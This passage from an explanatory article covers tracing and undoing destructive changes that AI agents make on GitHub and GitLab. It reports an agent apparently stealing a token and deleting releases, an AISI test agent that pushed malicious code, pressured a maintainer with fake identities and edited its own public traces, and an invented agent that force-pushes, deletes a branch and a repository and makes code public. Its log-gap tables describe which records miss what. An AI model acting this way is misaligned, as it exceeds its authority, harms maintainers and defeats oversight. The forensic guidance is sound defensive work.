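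It is less certain that an AI agent deleted the releases. The hackerbot-claw account described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, and the security company StepSecurity (2026) attributes the token theft and the takeover to the account. Cohen (2026) calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous" and counts 97 deleted releases. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) confirms that attackers stole a privileged token in late February, but its timeline mentions neither an AI agent nor the deleted releases.

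A branch name is part of the evidence for a link to hackerbot-claw. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) reports that Trivy's service account, `aqua-bot`, created branches with the same emoji name that hackerbot-claw had used in its pull requests. GitHub attributed the branches to `aqua-bot` because the stolen token belonged to that account. The shared name is strong evidence of a connection, but it can't show whether a person was directing the agent.

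The accounts also differ on what happened to the repository. StepSecurity says the attacker made it private on February 28, while the audit log timeline shows it being renamed on March 1. The attacker may have done both. Robert reports that the project lost about 25,000 stars and that its forks moved to another repository's network, as normally happens when a public GitHub repository becomes private. A `repo.access` entry would show whether the repository was made private, but none of these accounts includes one.

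The maintainers restored the repository from a clean copy that evening and published a new release. They found no changes to the source code, and others could check this by comparing commit hashes with their own copies. Files attached to releases are not part of Git history, so that check doesn't cover them. Robert writes that nobody can now independently verify the deleted files.

Robert also lists the stolen token's exact permissions as unknown. The weakness that exposed the token had existed since October 2025, but the maintainers had checked deployments of one of the project's websites only back to December. Robert doesn't explain that limit, but it may come from GitHub's default of keeping workflow logs for 90 days, since 90 days before March 1 was December 1.

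Aqua Security had not replaced all the exposed credentials, and on March 19 an attacker force-pushed 76 of the 77 version tags in a related repository, `trivy-action`. Aqua links the attack to a criminal group called TeamPCP, and there is no clear evidence that an agent carried it out. The attacker copied the original commits' authors, dates and messages to the new commits, which made them look old. But the new commits lacked the originals' signatures, and some supposedly from 2021 had a parent from March 2026. Aqua deleted the tags or pointed them back at commits it had verified.

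The security advisory for the March attack, republished by GCVE (2026), cites "our audit log" in a footnote as the source for the start of the suspicious activity, but doesn't quote the entry.

### An agent that edited its own traces

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an agent that tried and failed to add malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub. AISI was testing models' hacking abilities with internet access on and some safety filters off. The agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, opened a pull request containing the code, then used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to approve the code.

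AISI's security staff discovered this on July 28, 2026, when their monitoring flagged unusual network traffic. They stopped the tests and reviewed the transcripts of all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. GitHub helped remove what the agent had left behind, but AISI still can't tell when the agent understood it was acting in the real world.

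After someone challenged the pull request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, argues this is why independent records mattered. AISI had the transcripts because it ran the agent, but the project's maintainer saw only the agent's public activity, which the agent could edit.

### An invented case, found on day 9

None of these accounts gives enough detail to compare the platforms, so the following case is invented. On Tuesday, November 10, 2026, Mira asks an agent on her laptop to prepare `shop` for publication as open source the following month. The agent has a separate access token on her account, with administrator rights. Within six minutes, it makes four changes:

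| Time (UTC) | Change |
|---|---|
| 09:10 | Force-pushes `fix` over HTTPS, replacing commit C with D |
| 09:12 | Deletes the unmerged branch `search`, which points to commit E, through the API |
| 09:15 | Makes `shop` public |
| 09:16 | Deletes a second repository, `shop-tools` |

No protection rule covers either branch. Nine days later, on November 19, Tomas tries to clone `shop-tools` and can't find it. Mira revokes the agent's token, makes `shop` private again and starts to investigate.

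### The force push

On GitHub, Mira asks for the past month's activity on `fix`:

```
GET /repos/example-org/shop/activity?ref=fix&time_period=month
```

The reply contains a force push by `mira` at 09:10, with C as the old commit and D as the new one. If she had asked for the past week, she would have missed it.

She can now create a branch at C through the API. She can also do it on the website by opening the page for commit C, replacing `/commit/` in the address with `/tree/`, and using the branch menu on the resulting page. The website method is based on advice from GitHub Support in an old forum thread, *Recover commits deleted by force push*.

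The remaining gap is the credential, because Mira also pushes as `mira`. GitHub deleted the `git.push` event on November 17. If her company streams the audit log, she can search the saved files instead, for example with the program `jq`:

```
jq 'select(.action == "git.push" and .actor == "mira"
  and .repo == "example-org/shop")' audit.json
```

The event from 09:10 has the hash of the agent's token.

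On GitLab, she requests all of the project's activity for the day:

```
GET /projects/example-group%2Fshop/events?after=2026-11-09&before=2026-11-11
```

The entry for `fix` has both hashes but doesn't show whether the push was forced, so she runs the ancestry test to find out. If GitLab no longer has C, she needs a colleague's copy. If she has GitLab Ultimate and had set up an audit event stream, she can also find the IP address the push came from, but not the token it used.

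### The deleted branch

Mira next looks for deleted branches in `shop`. She leaves out the branch name in case the agent deleted more than one:

```
GET /repos/example-org/shop/activity?activity_type=branch_deletion&time_period=month
```

The entry for `search` lists E as the old commit. Before she restores the branch, she can test whether E is an ancestor of `main`. If it isn't, she should also compare the files, because a colleague could have squashed the work into `main`.

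The credential behind this change is harder to find than the one behind the force push. GitHub leaves API deletions out of the Git events that customers can download, so an owner probably couldn't have found the token even on November 10. A stream with `api.request` events turned on may contain the `DELETE` request and the token's hash.

On GitLab, the request for the day's activity has already returned the deletion, with E in `commit_from`. Mira checks that E matches the new commit in the branch's previous push, since GitLab has sometimes recorded the wrong commit. GitLab's streamed Git event covers Git traffic over SSH and HTTPS, so it probably doesn't cover a deletion through the API.

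### The public repository

For the change of visibility, an organization owner searches GitHub's audit log:

```
action:repo.access repo:example-org/shop created:2026-11-10
```

The entry shows that `mira` changed the repository from private to public at 09:15. On Enterprise Cloud, the entry should also include the hash of the agent's token, and GitHub keeps the entry for 180 days. It partly makes up for the missing push event. The agent was using Mira's account five minutes after the force push, so it probably made the push too, though she could have been working at the same time.

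Mira also needs to know who copied the code during those nine days. Clones are Git events, so without a stream an owner can get only those since November 12. More of these events expire every day, so the owner should download them before doing anything else. GitHub's traffic page counts a repository's clones over the past 14 days but doesn't identify who made them. Mira should replace any password in the code, whatever these records show.

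On GitLab Premium or Ultimate, she can request the project's saved audit events:

```
GET /projects/example-group%2Fshop/audit_events?created_after=2026-11-10&created_before=2026-11-11
```

The `project_visibility_level_updated` entry should have the old and new values. A stream would add clones by signed-in users, but not by anonymous visitors.

Neither platform's entry shows that Mira wanted to publish `shop` a month later. She needs her original request in the agent's session log to show that.

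### The deleted repository

The owner searches GitHub's audit log again, this time without a repository name, to find everything that anyone deleted that day:

```
action:repo.destroy created:2026-11-10
```

The audit log has one entry, for `shop-tools`, with `mira` as the actor. The owner can restore the repository until February 8, 2027, unless it belongs to a fork network with other repositories. After it is restored, someone has to set its team permissions again.

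The agent may also have rewritten branches in `shop-tools` before deleting it. Mira can't open the activity page until the owner restores the repository, and GitHub doesn't make clear whether its old activity entries come back too. She should compare the restored branches with a colleague's clone.

On GitLab, an Owner finds `project_deletion_marked` in the group's audit log. On GitLab.com, the team can restore the project until December 10. Under the seven-day wait used until July 2025, GitLab.com would have permanently deleted it two days before Tomas noticed. If the log also contains `project_destroyed`, the agent has already permanently deleted the project, and the team has to rebuild it from clones.

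### The same case on four plans

The table shows what Mira's team could find or restore on November 19. The columns with a stream assume that someone set it up before November 10 and that it was working.

| Question | GitHub Team | GitHub Enterprise Cloud, no stream | GitHub Enterprise Cloud, with stream | GitLab Premium | GitLab Ultimate, with stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old commit of `fix` | C | C | C | C | C |
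| Was the push forced? | Yes, marked | Yes, marked | Yes, marked | Yes, after a test | Yes, after a test |
| Credential for the push | No record | Expired | Agent's token | No record | IP address only |
| Old commit of `search` | E | E | E | E | E |
| Credential for the branch deletion | No record | No record | Perhaps, with `api.request` on | No record | Probably no record |
| Old visibility of `shop` | Private | Private | Private | Probably recorded | Probably recorded |
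| Clones of `shop` | Totals only | Events since November 12 | Events since November 10 | No audit record | Signed-in users only |
| Account that deleted `shop-tools` | `mira` | `mira` | `mira` | `mira` | `mira` |
| Last day to restore `shop-tools` | February 8 | February 8 | February 8 | December 10 | December 10 |

On GitLab Ultimate without a stream, the answers would be the same as on Premium. The GitLab dates are for GitLab.com and assume that the agent didn't ask for immediate removal.

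GitHub's guide to token data is for enterprises, so a Team organization may not be able to identify the token for any of the four changes. Its owners would have to rely on the agent's session log to separate the agent's work from Mira's. A bot account for the agent would have avoided this problem.

Only some of the answers depend on when the problem was discovered. If Tomas had tried to clone `shop-tools` on November 16, an Enterprise Cloud owner without a stream could still have downloaded the force push's audit event and matched its token. If he had tried on December 11, the GitHub repository could still have been restored, but the GitLab project would probably have been gone.
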